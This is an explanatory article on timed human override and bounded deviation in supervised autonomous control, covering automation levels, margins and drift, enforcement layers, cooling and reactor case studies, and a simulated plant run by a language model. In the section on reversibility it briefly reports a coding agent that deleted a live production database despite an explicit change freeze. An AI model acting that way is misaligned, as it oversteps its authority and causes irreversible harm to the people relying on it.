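# Timed Human Override and Bounded Deviation in Supervised Autonomous Control

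## What a timed override is

A timed override divides control between an automated system and the person who supervises it. The system makes small changes by itself. Before a larger change, it notifies the operator and waits a set time, during which the operator can stop the change. In the usual design, the change goes ahead if no objection arrives. A system that chooses and carries out actions itself, while a human operator can see what it does and intervene, is called a *supervised autonomous system*. Engineers have built versions of the timed override into aircraft, cars, industrial plants, medical devices, air-defence systems and software agents. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have discussed it since the late 1970s, mostly as one step on a longer scale of automation.

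For example, a controller might adjust the setpoint of a plant that supplies chilled water to a large building. The setpoint is the temperature at which the plant tries to keep the water, and the operators have approved 7 °C. The controller may move the setpoint by up to 1 °C on its own. To move it by 1 to 3 °C, it must notify the operator and wait 10 minutes. Any larger move needs the operator's agreement.

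The 7 °C setting is the *baseline*, the plan, setting or course that a human has approved and from which the controller measures deviations. The *margin* is the largest deviation the system may make without asking, here 1 °C, and acting within it is *bounded deviation*. Suppose that at 02:00 on a cool night the controller calculates that moving to 9 °C would save electricity. Because 9 °C is outside the margin, the controller sends a *notice*, a message with the intended action and the deadline for objections, in this case a change of setpoint to 9 °C at 02:10. The 10 minutes before the deadline are the *override window*. An *override* is any command that cancels, changes, postpones or stops the action, so the operator might refuse the move, limit it to 8.5 °C or postpone it until the day shift arrives. The *default on expiry* is what happens if nobody has answered by 02:10. In this plant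 the default is to proceed, but it could also be to hold at 7 °C, move to a safe state or ask someone else. Designers must choose the default before the system sends its first notice.

The operator's silence does not count as approval under this definition, so the baseline stays at 7 °C even after the water setpoint rises to 9 °C. Raising the setpoint another 1.5 °C an hour later would put it 3.5 °C above the baseline, and the controller would need the operator's agreement to do that.

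The value of the 10-minute wait depends on the plant and the operator. *Time to harm* is the time left before a situation causes damage if nobody acts. If a pump fails and the building's computers will overheat in 25 minutes, a 10-minute wait uses two fifths of that time. A *safe state* is a condition in which the system can remain without causing harm, such as a stopped vehicle. In the cooling plant, the approved 7 °C may be a safe state as long as the equipment works. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's proposal without checking it against other evidence. An operator who has seen two hundred sensible notices may let the next one run out without checking the weather or the load, and under this arrangement can accept the proposal without pressing a button.

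### Supervisory control

The research began with undersea vehicles. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people remotely control these vehicles and their mechanical arms and sensors. Murky water and communication delays make it hard to steer every joint of a remote arm by hand. Under *supervisory control*, a computer runs the machine for short periods and in restricted conditions, while a person watches, occasionally reprograms the computer and takes over when necessary.

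Olson and Wuennenberg, in *Autonomy Based Human-Vehicle Interface Standards for Remotely Operated Aircraft*, describe Sheridan's model of this for aircraft without a pilot on board. The operator enters goals, such as waypoints and speeds, into one computer. That computer passes them to a lower-level computer, which translates them into actuator commands. The operator has five roles: planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. In the cooling plant, the operators plan when they choose 7 °C and teach when they enter that temperature and the margin. They monitor the temperatures, intervene with an override, and learn when a run of bad proposals leads them to narrow the margin.

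Sheridan, in *Automation*, places diagnosing between monitoring and intervening. Diagnosing is probably the role that matters most for a timed override, because the operator has to do it within the window. The operator has 10 minutes to see the notice, work out whether 9 °C is a good idea that night, and answer. Monitoring alone is a weak basis for that decision. Olson and Wuennenberg report research in which operators scanned their displays rather ineffectively for unwanted behaviour by the automation, and add that a deviation may be hard to detect later if the operator misses it in the first check after entering an instruction. A notice partly remedies this by showing the operator the change before it happens.

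### The ten levels

Sheridan and Verplank's report is best known for a scale of ten levels that runs from full human control to full automation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens restated it in 2000, in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, and most later writers use that wording. Shortened and partly reworded, it runs:

1. The computer offers no assistance; the human makes all decisions and takes all actions.
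2. The computer offers a complete set of alternatives.
3. It narrows the selection down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It executes that suggestion if the human approves.
6. It allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution.
7. It executes automatically, then necessarily informs the human.
8. It informs the human only if asked.
9. It chooses for itself whether to tell the human.
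10. It makes every decision and carries it out without regard to the human.

The timed override is level 6, and its definition needs exact wording because levels 5 and 7 are similar. At level 5, the system proposes an action and takes it only if the human approves. At level 6, it proposes an action, waits, and then acts unless the human objects. At level 7, it acts first and then informs the human. The cooling plant's operator would receive the same message about 9 °C at all three levels, but at level 5 the water stays at 7 °C until the operator agrees, at level 6 it starts to warm at 02:10 unless the operator objects, and at level 7 it is already warming.

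The printed versions of levels 5 to 7 differ by no more than a word or two. Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, reproduces the table of 2000, and Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, gives a simplified version that Sheridan published in 1992. Web summaries are less reliable. Clark, in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, an online digest of the 2000 paper, describes level 5 as a computer that executes its recommendation if the human does not intervene, and places action after an unanswered time limit at level 7. This reverses level 5, which requires the human's approval before the computer acts. A plant manager who relied on such a summary and ordered "level 5" for large changes could get a controller that moves the setpoint by 5 °C because the operator was away and did not object.

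A deadline does not by itself put a system at level 6. Inagaki's example is TCAS, the collision-avoidance system in airliners, which gives pilots instructions such as "climb, climb, climb". Pilots should begin the manoeuvre within 5 seconds. But TCAS cannot fly the aircraft, so if the pilots do nothing the aircraft carries on as before, and Inagaki places the system at level 4. The 5 seconds are a limit on the pilots' response, and there is no machine action for them to veto.

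### What an operator's silence means

In practice, levels 5 to 7 differ mainly in what the system does when the operator does not respond. Under *approval*, the system does not act until the operator agrees. Under a *timed veto*, it proceeds unless the operator objects within the window. Under *monitoring*, it acts at once, while the operator watches and can interrupt.

| Design | Operator agrees | Operator objects | Nobody answers |
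|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | The action happens | No action | No action |
| Timed veto | The action happens | No action | The action happens when the window closes |
| Monitoring | The action is already under way | The operator interrupts or reverses it | The action stands |

Approval and the timed veto give the same results when the operator is attentive. They differ when the operator is asleep, overloaded or out of the room, because a lack of response counts as refusal under approval and as consent under a timed veto. Approval can therefore leave useful changes undone, while the timed veto can let through bad changes that nobody examined. Experiments are needed to find out how often each happens with real operators.

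Level 7 guarantees only that the human learns of the action, so it differs slightly from monitoring, although the two are often treated as the same. *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005) distinguishes "Inform" authority from "Override" authority. Under "Inform", a subordinate (human or machine) must report what it has done, but the supervisor cannot override it. Under "Override", the supervisor can also intervene, but this undoes only what is reversible. An operator can move a setpoint back, with some energy use and wear, but cannot recall a missile.

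Aviation has its own names for these designs. C. E. Billings, who wrote on human-centred aircraft automation for NASA, arranged them along a continuum that Olson and Wuennenberg reproduce. It begins with direct manual control, followed by assisted manual control, in which automated systems implement the operator's inputs, and shared control, in which the automation also modifies and shapes those inputs. In management by delegation, the automation follows specific instructions. In *management by consent*, it pursues general goals but does not act until the operator consents. In *management by exception*, it performs every required action unless the operator intervenes manually or reprograms it. The continuum ends with autonomous operation, which needs no human attention and may allow no intervention.

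Management by consent is the same as approval, but management by exception is broader than timed veto, which can mislead readers of the aviation literature. Olson and Wuennenberg illustrate Billings's modes with a collision-avoidance manoeuvre. Under management by consent, the aircraft requests permission before it turns, whereas under management by exception it starts to turn without waiting, and the operator can intervene afterwards if the manoeuvre was inappropriate. This report calls the second arrangement monitoring. Miller's "Override" authority is similarly broad. The subordinate proceeds until the supervisor intervenes, and Miller mentions only in passing that the two might agree on a lag period in which the subordinate waits. Whether a claim about "management by exception" applies to a system with a 10-minute window therefore depends on whether the operator was told before or after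 the action.

Olson and Wuennenberg say that consent is meaningful only if the operator has enough information and time to judge the proposal, and research they cite suggests that this is hard to provide under time pressure. Exception removes the request but, they say, may demand even more of the operator, who has to recognise what the system is doing and why, and then find a way to stop it. A timed veto eases the time pressure if the window is long enough, but it doesn't help the operator understand what the system is doing. Miller adds that an intervention can come too late or destabilise the system, and he leaves the supervisor to manage both problems.

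Windows also differ in what happens when they end without a response. The cooling plant's controller treats silence as permission and goes ahead. A vigilance device in a train cab prompts the driver and applies the brakes if no response follows within a short time, because it is designed to treat silence as a sign that nobody is in charge. Level 6 covers only windows that end with the system proceeding, because the words "before automatic execution" make that the default. If the plant's controller kept the 10 minutes but held at 7 °C when they ran out, the plant would be at level 5 with a deadline.

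Some systems that give the user time to respond are not level 6, because they act only if the user approves. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) describes software that helps a user sort documents into topics. The software proposes merging or splitting groups of documents, gives the user some time to accept or decline, and makes the change only if the user clicks "accept".

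### What a single scale leaves out

The ten levels have drawn much criticism. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, calls the list "mind-limiting" because a single line from human control to automation implies that more automation always means less control. He wants designers to treat the two as separate quantities and, for many tasks, to aim high on both. He also quotes Sheridan's own remark of 2000 that the level descriptions had been "taken more seriously than were expected", and a 2012 report for the US Defense Science Board that found levels of autonomy "unproductive" as the scientific grounding for a development roadmap. These objections apply mainly to treating level 10 as the goal. They are much weaker against using levels 5, 6 and 7 as names for what happens when an operator agrees, objects or stays silent, although a level number omits a lot even for that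 purpose.

It omits which task the system has automated. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens recognised this and divided the work into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action, each of which can have its own level. The cooling controller may read its thermometers without human involvement but still have to wait before it acts on the readings. Miller divides the work more finely. In his example of an aircraft sent to photograph a target, the subordinate might need approval to take off, have full authority over the flight to the target, and only recommend how to take the picture.

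The length of the window, *T*, is also missing. The wording of level 6, "a restricted time", fits both 10 seconds and 10 minutes. As *T* shrinks towards zero, the operator loses any real chance to object beforehand, and the timed veto turns into monitoring. As *T* grows without limit, the action never happens by default, and if the operator can also release it early with a yes, the design becomes approval. Level 6 therefore covers a range of designs between its two neighbours, and a designer who chooses it still has most of the important decisions to make. For some machines, no value of *T* would work. Shneiderman lists airbags and anti-lock brakes among the devices that leave no time for human intervention.

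Autonomy also depends on the size of the action. Miller treats the resources that a subordinate may commit as a separate dimension of delegation. An assistant who can make $5,000 decisions on the company's credit line has more autonomy than one who must bring every decision over $100 to the boss, even if both follow the same rule about asking. The cooling plant therefore has different levels for different temperature changes. It is at level 7 for half a degree, provided that the controller reports the change, level 6 for 2 °C, and level 5 for 4 °C. The boundaries between these bands affect the operator's night as much as the levels do. Cutting the margin from 1 °C to 0.1 °C would leave the levels unchanged, but the operator would get notices for adjustments that the controller used to make alone.

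## Limits on what the system may change by itself

A programmer given a margin of "1 °C" still needs to know which temperature to measure it from, how fast the controller may move, whether ten small moves count separately or together, and whether the permission covers switching off a chiller as well as changing a setpoint. Some answers leave the system with no effective limit.

### Writing down a margin

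The most common rule limits the size of the deviation:

|u − u₀| ≤ δ

Here u is the setting the controller wants, u₀ is the baseline (7 °C in the cooling plant) and δ is the margin (1 °C), so the controller may choose any setting from 6 to 8 °C. The margins above and below the baseline need not be equal, since water that is too warm usually does more damage than water that is too cold.

A rate limit compares each setting with the one before it:

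|uₖ − uₖ₋₁| ≤ s

where k numbers the decisions and s is the largest single step. It protects equipment from sudden changes and gives people time to notice a trend. For a machine that is either on or off, the equivalent is a minimum time between switches. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe a plant whose chillers could not turn on and off more than once every 2 hours.

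Neither rule limits the total amount of movement. A controller that decides every five minutes could swing between 6 and 8 °C all day without leaving its margin, and those swings would add up to 576 °C of movement in 24 hours. A cumulative budget B rules this out by adding up the steps over a period:

Σ |uₖ − uₖ₋₁| ≤ B

Some permissions are lists of allowed actions instead of numerical limits. In *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026), a language model helps run a simulated chemical plant and is allowed five main commands. It can change a setpoint within a fixed range, change the feed rate, start a standby pump, operate auxiliary equipment such as emergency cooling, or do nothing. The advantage of a list is that it forbids any action the designer forgot to consider.

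Reversibility is relevant to all of these limits. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) writes about software security, where some attacks move too fast for anyone to approve each response. He proposes an *action envelope*, a class of actions that an accountable person authorises in advance. These actions must be reversible within a time that the organisation can tolerate. The machine needs approval for any other action, and cannot take it if there is no time to wait. Blocking a suspicious network address fits inside the envelope if the block expires automatically. Ghanem ranks reversibility above his other criteria, which include the severity of the harm, because it "converts an error into a cost". He cites a coding agent that deleted a live production database in 2025 despite an explicit freeze on changes, where a snapshot of the database limited the damage.

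A reversible command can still have an irreversible effect. The cooling controller can quickly return the setpoint to 7 °C, but that does not repair a computer that has already overheated. Luo and colleagues therefore required their controller to respect 59 constraints on its actions, such as the permitted range of a setpoint, and 24 on later sensor readings, such as temperatures and flow rates. A controller can guarantee the action constraints by never sending a forbidden command, but to meet the sensor constraints it has to predict how the plant will respond, and the prediction may be wrong.

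The lists of rules took a lot of work to write. According to Luo and colleagues, facility managers could say whether a situation was acceptable but had never had to set out every rule in advance. Some combinations of rules left the controller with no permitted action, so the engineers had to find and remove the conflicts.

### The drift problem

Suppose the programmer applies the cooling plant's 1 °C limit to the last setting instead of the baseline. At 02:00 the controller moves the water from 7 to 8 °C. At 02:05 it moves from 8 to 9 °C, and by 02:20 it has reached 12 °C in five steps. Every step obeys the limit, so the operator receives no notice, although the plant's rules require the operator's agreement for any deviation above 3 °C. In general, n steps of size δ permit a total deviation of

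|uₙ − u₀| ≤ nδ

which grows for as long as the controller keeps moving. With a limit measured from the fixed baseline, the move to 8 °C goes ahead, but the request for 9 °C is 2 °C from the baseline and triggers a notice.

Small changes can add up without malice or malfunction. If each extra degree saves a little electricity, a controller designed to save electricity will keep requesting another. The same thing happened outside engineering when a software agent delayed one meeting almost 50 times. A cap on the length of each delay would not have limited the total.

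A designer can use a step limit safely by pairing it with a fixed range. Luo and colleagues' controller generated each candidate setting by stepping up or down from the previous one. The step had a minimum and maximum size, which controlled how fast the settings could change, and fixed upper and lower bounds kept them within a set range.

A cumulative budget or a re-approved baseline can also limit drift. The table shows how far each rule would let the water warm if the controller requested an increase of up to 1 °C at every opportunity.

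| Rule | End of day 1 | End of day 2 | End of day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 °C from the last setting | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| 1 °C from a fixed baseline | 8 °C | 8 °C | 8 °C |
| 1 °C from the last setting, with 2 °C of movement a day | 9 °C | 11 °C | 17 °C |
| 1 °C from a baseline that the operator resets to the current setting each morning | 8 °C | 9 °C | 12 °C |

The daily budget stops the runaway on the first night but only slows it over the week. To stop it over the week as well, the designer must either require a person to renew the budget once it is used up or add a fixed range. A budget also counts useful movement. Going from 7 to 8 °C and back uses the whole 2 °C, so the controller could use up its budget in the morning and be unable to respond to a hot afternoon. If moves back towards the baseline don't count, the same trip uses only 1 °C and the controller can always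 return.

A fixed baseline goes out of date, and re-approval lets an operator move it. If 9 °C is right for the whole winter, a baseline of 7 °C produces a notice every time the controller is about to raise the water to 9 °C. Moving the baseline removes those notices, but somebody has to review each move, and an operator who agrees to one more degree each morning reaches 12 °C by the fifth day without approving a large change. The review should therefore show the distance from the original baseline, and an outer limit should stay fixed regardless of the daily approvals. Silence should also leave the baseline unchanged. Otherwise, the cooling plant's timed veto would let the water warm by up to 3 °C every 10 minutes while the operator slept.

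### Enforcing the limit outside the controller

A limit written into the controller can fail when the controller fails, so engineers usually put a separate layer between the controller and the equipment. This layer compares each request from the controller with the stored limits and determines what reaches the pumps and valves.

The simplest such layer is a *clamp*, which replaces an excessive request with the nearest permitted value:

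v = min(max(u, u₀ − δ), u₀ + δ)

The clamp reduces a request for 9 °C to 8 °C. In a timed-override system, it could apply the 8 °C immediately and send a notice about the remaining degree.

Clamping works less well when settings depend on each other. Suppose the controller asks for warmer water and a higher flow, so that the building gets the same cooling. If the clamp accepts the temperature but blocks the extra flow, the building gets less cooling than under either the old settings or the proposed ones. The layer could reject the whole request, or it could scale every part of it equally. A *reference governor* does the latter. Dave, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Design of a Supervisory Control System for Autonomous Operation of Advanced Reactors*, give its basic form as

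vₖ = vₖ₋₁ + κₖ(rₖ − vₖ₋₁)

where rₖ is the request, vₖ₋₁ is the last setting that the governor passed on, and κₖ is a number between 0 and 1. At κ = 0 nothing changes, at κ = 1 the whole request goes through, and at κ = 0.5 a request to move from 7 to 9 °C becomes a move to 8 °C. The formula starts from the last setting, which looks like an invitation to drift. But the governor chooses κ so that the predicted temperatures and other outputs stay within absolute limits, and repeated requests cannot move those. Because κ is a single number, one tight limit holds back every setting in the request. *Toward Physics-Guided Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* takes another approach for data-centre cooling and searches for the smallest change that makes an unsafe action safe.

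An *interlock* monitors the condition of the plant instead of the request. When a measurement crosses a threshold, the interlock overrides whatever command is in force. OperAItor has eleven interlocks. One stops the reactor's heating and starts emergency cooling when the temperature reaches 348 K. It stays latched until the temperature falls below 345 K and someone requests a reset, which prevents it from switching on and off around the threshold. Six of the eleven also shut down the plant.

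The *Simplex architecture* combines a complicated controller, a simple, verified backup, and a monitor that switches control between them. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed it in the 1990s for systems whose best controller was too complicated to verify. *Runtime assurance* is the broader term for designs in which a monitor checks an unverified component and hands control to a trusted one before the system becomes unsafe.

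The monitor must switch to the simple controller before the plant reaches its limit, because the simple controller needs time to bring the plant back under control. Engineers first work out the set of conditions from which the simple controller can still keep the plant safe. The complicated controller may continue only if the plant is certain to remain in that set until the monitor's next check.

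Suppose the cooling plant's water must stay below 13 °C. After a fault it warms by 0.4 °C a minute, and the simple controller needs 6 minutes to start another chiller. The water warms by 2.4 °C in that time, so recovery has to begin by 10.6 °C. If the monitor checks every 5 minutes, the water could warm by another 2 °C between checks, so the monitor has to switch to the simple controller at 8.6 °C. This would rule out the proposed 9 °C setting. Checking every minute raises the threshold to 10.2 °C, which would allow the 9 °C setting. Less frequent checks therefore narrow the range of usable settings even when no fault occurs.

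### What must be trusted

With a separate layer, the plant's safety depends on the enforcement code, the stored limits and baseline, the sensors, the connection to the equipment and any backup controller, and no longer on the complicated controller being right. The complicated controller must have no way to edit the limits. In OperAItor, the language model cannot change protective thresholds, retune the ordinary controllers or write values directly to the equipment.

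A faulty sensor can let the process leave its safe range even when every command stays within the permitted limits. One of OperAItor's simulated faults makes a pressure sensor read 1.2 bar too low. The reactor normally runs at 3.0 bar, and the permitted setpoints run from 2.5 to 3.4 bar. If the ordinary controller brings the faulty reading back to 3.0 bar, the true pressure is 4.2 bar, above the 4.00 bar at which the first pressure interlock acts. The simulated interlock responds correctly because it reads the simulation's true state. An interlock in a real plant needs its own sensor, which can also be wrong.

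Luo and colleagues found many such faults in real buildings. The chillers' temperature readings drifted away from those of the sensor in the shared water pipe, then jumped when someone recalibrated the chillers' sensors. Other sensors stuck at one value or gave physically impossible readings. Some used different units from the constants in the rules, so comparing a reading with its limit would have been meaningless until the engineers corrected the mismatch.

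Predictive checks also depend on a model of the plant. Dave and colleagues' reference governor runs a linear model forward from the current state and accepts only as much of the requested change as the model predicts will stay within the limits. If the real plant heats up more than the model predicts, the governor can approve a change that exceeds the limits. Designers can allow for disturbances up to a chosen size, but the guarantee then holds only for errors up to that size.

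A model can fit historical data well and still be useless for checking limits. The predictions of Luo and colleagues' early models often depended only on the state of the plant and not on the proposed action, so a harmful setting and a harmless one got nearly the same prediction. The old rule-based controller had kept many settings constant, so the historical data contained little evidence of what happened when they changed. The engineers found the flaw by changing one setting at a time in the model, such as a chiller's temperature by half a degree Fahrenheit, and comparing the predicted effect on energy use with what they expected. They then chose the model's inputs more carefully and trained it only on data from periods when the learned controller had been running.

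A second check adds little if it fails in the same situations as the controller. Ghanem writes the chance that an error escapes as

P = E[b]·E[t] + Cov(b, t)

where b is the probability that the controller makes an error in a given situation, t is the probability that the check misses it, and the averages run over all situations. Suppose a sensor fault is present 10% of the time. During the fault the controller proposes a harmful change half the time and the check misses every one, while otherwise neither fails. The average error rate is 5% and the average miss rate 10%, which would suggest that 0.5% of decisions go wrong. The true figure is 5%, ten times as high. Buying the check from another supplier doesn't help if both products read the same sensor.

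### Cooling systems in operation

The best-known live system of this kind cools Google's data centres. At first it only made recommendations, and managers decided on each one. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported savings of around 40% in the cooling systems under this arrangement. Operators told the developers that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. In 2018 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind announced that the software was controlling the cooling directly.

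*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system in which cloud software receives readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predict how possible actions would affect energy use, and the software picks the ones that should use the least energy while meeting the safety constraints. It discards actions in which it has low confidence and checks the rest against a list of operator-defined constraints. The data centre's local control system then checks the instructions against its own constraints before carrying them out. If continuous monitoring detects a violation, the system automatically moves to a neutral state, gradually enough to avoid sudden changes.

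Operators' commands override the AI's, and operators can leave AI control at any time, which returns the site to its ordinary rules. Gamble and Gao describe no notice or waiting period before each action, so this is monitoring with pre-set limits rather than a timed veto. As in Simplex, a simpler controller stands ready as a backup, but Gamble and Gao do not report that it was formally verified.

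The published savings rose from 12% at launch to around 30% after nine months, measured as energy per unit of cooling against the site's historical performance. The comparison is between different periods, so it cannot fully separate the controller's effect from other changes. It also does not show how much the limits reduced the savings. Gamble and Gao say they deliberately kept the system within a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for safety and reliability, and planned to widen the range later. Their figures end in July 2018.

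In the method's next published test, Luo and colleagues worked with the building-management company Trane to adapt it for a university campus and for a mixed-use complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. At each decision, their controller generated up to 100,000 permitted combinations of settings, and a group of neural networks predicted the energy use and later sensor readings for each one. The controller added a multiple of the disagreement between the networks to each predicted reading and discarded the combination if the total exceeded a limit. The more the networks disagreed, the further below the limit the predicted reading had to be.

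Hand-written rules, rather than the learned model, determined how many chillers to run, because a chiller that had just stopped could not restart for some time and the model predicted only 15 minutes ahead. The controller also did not set the order in which chillers ran, because the consequences lasted for weeks. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the controller handed control back to the existing rules whenever it had no safe action to take.

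These tests give better evidence on savings than the data-centre figures. The learned controller and Trane's rules alternated daily for three months at each site. The analysis excluded the two hours after each handover and compared hours with similar weather and cooling load. The learned controller used 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the mixed-use complex than Trane's rules, which Trane had already tuned for the project. It kept within the sensor limits most of the time, about as often as the old rules did. Neither could comply perfectly, partly because the project team had set some limits too tightly. In several cases the old rules took actions that the limits denied to the learned controller, and the team then relaxed those limits. Relaxing them may well have been right, but it changed the system's authority and deserves the same scrutiny as the original margin.

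None of this establishes what the data-centre system does today. Luo and colleagues call their core algorithm similar to the one that controls cooling in Google's data centres, and they describe it as *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns from the results of its actions. The 2026 survey, however, counts the two commercial buildings as confirmed reinforcement learning but does not count the data centres without a public primary source that establishes it. It also describes the work in the two buildings as live field experiments rather than a broad, lasting deployment.

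### A language model in a simulated chemical plant

OperAItor tests the same division between a capable controller and fixed limits, but only in simulation. Its hypothetical plant makes acetone in a reactor and purifies it in a distillation column. Ordinary controllers regulate pressures, temperatures and liquid levels. When monitoring software detects a fault, a language model proposes up to three commands from its permitted list. A shared check rejects unknown commands and out-of-range settings. The interlocks stay active throughout and take priority over the model's commands.

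In one scenario, the drum that collects liquid from the column was leaking. With no additional check, the language model lowered the drum's target level, a permitted command that drew off more liquid. The plant shut down at about 23 minutes, compared with about 46 minutes when the model did not intervene. In another scenario, repeated reductions in feed and changes to a pressure setpoint upset the balance between the reactor and the column, and the plant stopped after the original fault had ended. Vyas and Mercangöz warn that their permitted ranges do not guarantee a safe outcome. The ranges limited each command separately, so they allowed commands that were harmful given the state of the plant.

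The trials covered four further checks. One had the language model review its own proposal in a second call. Another ran the proposal for 30 minutes in a *digital twin*, a copy of the simulation. A third applied fixed rules about evidence, authority and procedure, and the fourth added a 30-minute projection to those rules. The trials used four small language models and 20 fault scenarios, of which 18 ended in a plant stop when no model intervened.

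| Language model and decision schedule | No further check | Review by same model | Digital twin | Fixed rules | Fixed rules and projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, decisions on new events | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B, decisions on new events | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B, decisions on new events | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
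| Llama 3.2 3B, decisions on new events | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

The numbers are plant stops out of 20. Most of the improvement over 18 stops came from letting a model act at all within the restricted interface. Further checks clearly helped when GPT-5 nano could act every five minutes and when the weakest model, Llama, was in charge, but made little difference elsewhere. Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination only once per scenario, so differences of one or two stops may be due to chance. The two decision schedules also used different diagnostic methods and feedback, so they cannot be compared cleanly.

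The simulation favored the checks because the digital twin was an exact copy of the plant, with no model error, and because the plant's clock stopped while the software was deciding. Mistral with the digital twin took an average of 405 seconds per decision. In the fastest scenario, a failed pump would shut down the plant about 414 seconds after the fault began. Detecting the fault also takes time, so a decision of average length would have come too late in a running plant.

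The restricted interface also has a drawback. In four scenarios with a loss of condenser cooling, an offline search found no single permitted action that kept the plant within its safety envelope. Combinations of actions or extra equipment might have done better. In those cases the search selected escalation, which is sensible only if someone is available to receive it.

### Reactor control in simulation and on paper

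Dave and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory applied the reference governor to a simulated 320-megawatt reactor cooled by molten salt. The reactor must reduce power when demand for electricity falls. Three ordinary controllers manage its power and the temperatures at the core's inlet and outlet, but none directly controls the temperatures in the secondary salt loop that carries the heat away. In a 40% power reduction without the governor, the secondary temperature fell by about 2.2 °C at the heat exchanger's inlet and rose by about 6 °C at its outlet. These shifts matter because corrosion of metal in salt depends strongly on temperature.

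The governor sits above the ordinary controllers and can accept, reduce or reject a requested power change. In one example, an operator asks to reduce power from 100% to 60%, and the governor stops at 65% because going further would break a limit. The limits can change over time, so a diagnostic system could tighten them when a pump begins to leak. In the simulation, the governor kept the secondary temperatures within their limits during a 40% power reduction at 5% a minute, including when measurements were noisy and after the researchers changed the limits.

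Operators can bypass the governor and send settings straight to the ordinary controllers. This preserves human control if the governor fails, but it removes the governor's limits during the bypass. Dave and colleagues leave emergency protection to a separate plant protection system, which shuts down the reactor if conditions go beyond the normal operating region.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory had earlier proposed a similar separation for a small experimental reactor. *Transformational Challenge Reactor Autonomous Control System Framework and Key Enabling Technologies* (Cetiner and Ramuhalli, 2019) divides control into three layers. The lowest handles ordinary feedback control, the middle manages startup and shutdown, and the highest is reserved for complex planning. The middle layer uses a *finite state machine*, a program with a fixed set of operating modes and explicit rules for moving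 between them, which makes it easier to test than a planner that searches freely for actions. The reactor protection system remains separate, and the design uses components already approved for safety functions where possible. At the time, the framework had no operating results, and Oak Ridge had not yet decided how to build the planning layer.

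## The notice and the override command

At 02:00, the cooling plant's controller proposes a setpoint of 9 °C, and the operator has until 02:10 to decide whether to object. A message reading "setpoint 9 °C at 02:10" would count as a notice, but the operator would have to trust or refuse it without enough information to judge the change. The figures below are invented for the example.

| Item | In the cooling plant | What the operator can do with it |
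|---|---|---|
| Intended action | Raise the water from 7 to 9 °C, which is 2 °C above the approved baseline | See what would change and by how much |
| Reason | The air outside is at 4 °C and the computers are producing little heat | Check the weather and the load |
| Expected effect | Save 60 kWh by 06:00; warm the air entering the computers from 22 to 24 °C | Weigh the saving against the risk |
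| Uncertainty | The air could reach 26 °C; one sensor has sent no reading since 01:40 | Look for what could make the forecast wrong |
| Deadline | 02:10 | Decide how much checking is possible |
| Default on expiry | The change goes ahead | Know what silence will do |

The message should include the default action, even though the designers fixed it in advance, because someone who supervises several machines may not remember which of them proceed at the deadline and which hold.

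*Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes passive and active ways to communicate uncertainty. In the passive approach, the system attaches a confidence level to every proposal and the user acts accordingly, while in the active approach it warns the user when its confidence is low. A timed veto probably needs both, because an operator who sees "90% confident" on every notice has no particular reason to look closely at the one that matters.

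A longer notice isn't necessarily better. In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020) list biases that affect control-room decisions, including the tendency to seek information that has no bearing on the action and anchoring, or relying too heavily on the first piece of information. An operator who reads "9 °C" first may compare 8.5 °C with 9 °C and never ask whether the water should warm at all.

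Prompts in current software often omit most of what the table lists. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 software-agent products, many of them assistants that write code and run commands on a user's computer. Fifteen can pause and ask the user to approve an action. The simplest prompts ask whether to allow the action, without giving context. Others show the raw command, which programmers can usually judge but most other people cannot. A few products explain the risk, show the exact changes to a file, or give a summary that the user can expand. The most detailed prompts tend to be for file edits and whole plans. Prompts for single commands are far more common and often show just one line of code. The survey relied on public documentation and did not measure how well users understand the prompts.

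### From sent to understood

The log records when the controller sent the notice, but not whether the notice reached a screen, whether anyone looked at the screen, or whether that person worked out what 9 °C would do to the computers.

Suppose the controller starts a 10-minute timer when it sends the notice at 02:00. The message spends a minute in a busy network and appears at 02:01. The operator is inspecting a pump and returns at 02:08. Checking the weather, the load and the silent sensor would take 3 minutes, but the water starts to warm at 02:10. The log shows a full 10-minute window and no objection, although the operator had only 2 minutes. In general,

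usable time = T − (delivery delay + delay before anyone looks + time for the override to get back)

where T is the override window. How much usable time people need depends on the task.

In this example, starting the timer when the display confirms delivery would recover 1 minute. Starting it when the operator presses an "acknowledge" button would recover all 8 and move the deadline to 02:18. But an unacknowledged notice would then never start its timer, so the designer needs a separate rule for that case. The "acknowledge" and "approve" buttons must also be separate, or an operator who only means "I have seen this" could release the change early.

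An acknowledgement shows only that someone pressed a button. For rare and serious actions, the system could ask the operator to enter the new temperature or pick out the main risk before it starts the timer. That is better evidence of understanding, but it takes time and would be tiresome for routine changes. In a shared control room, each operator may also assume that a colleague is dealing with the notice, so the system should send it to a named person and show everyone else whether that person has answered.

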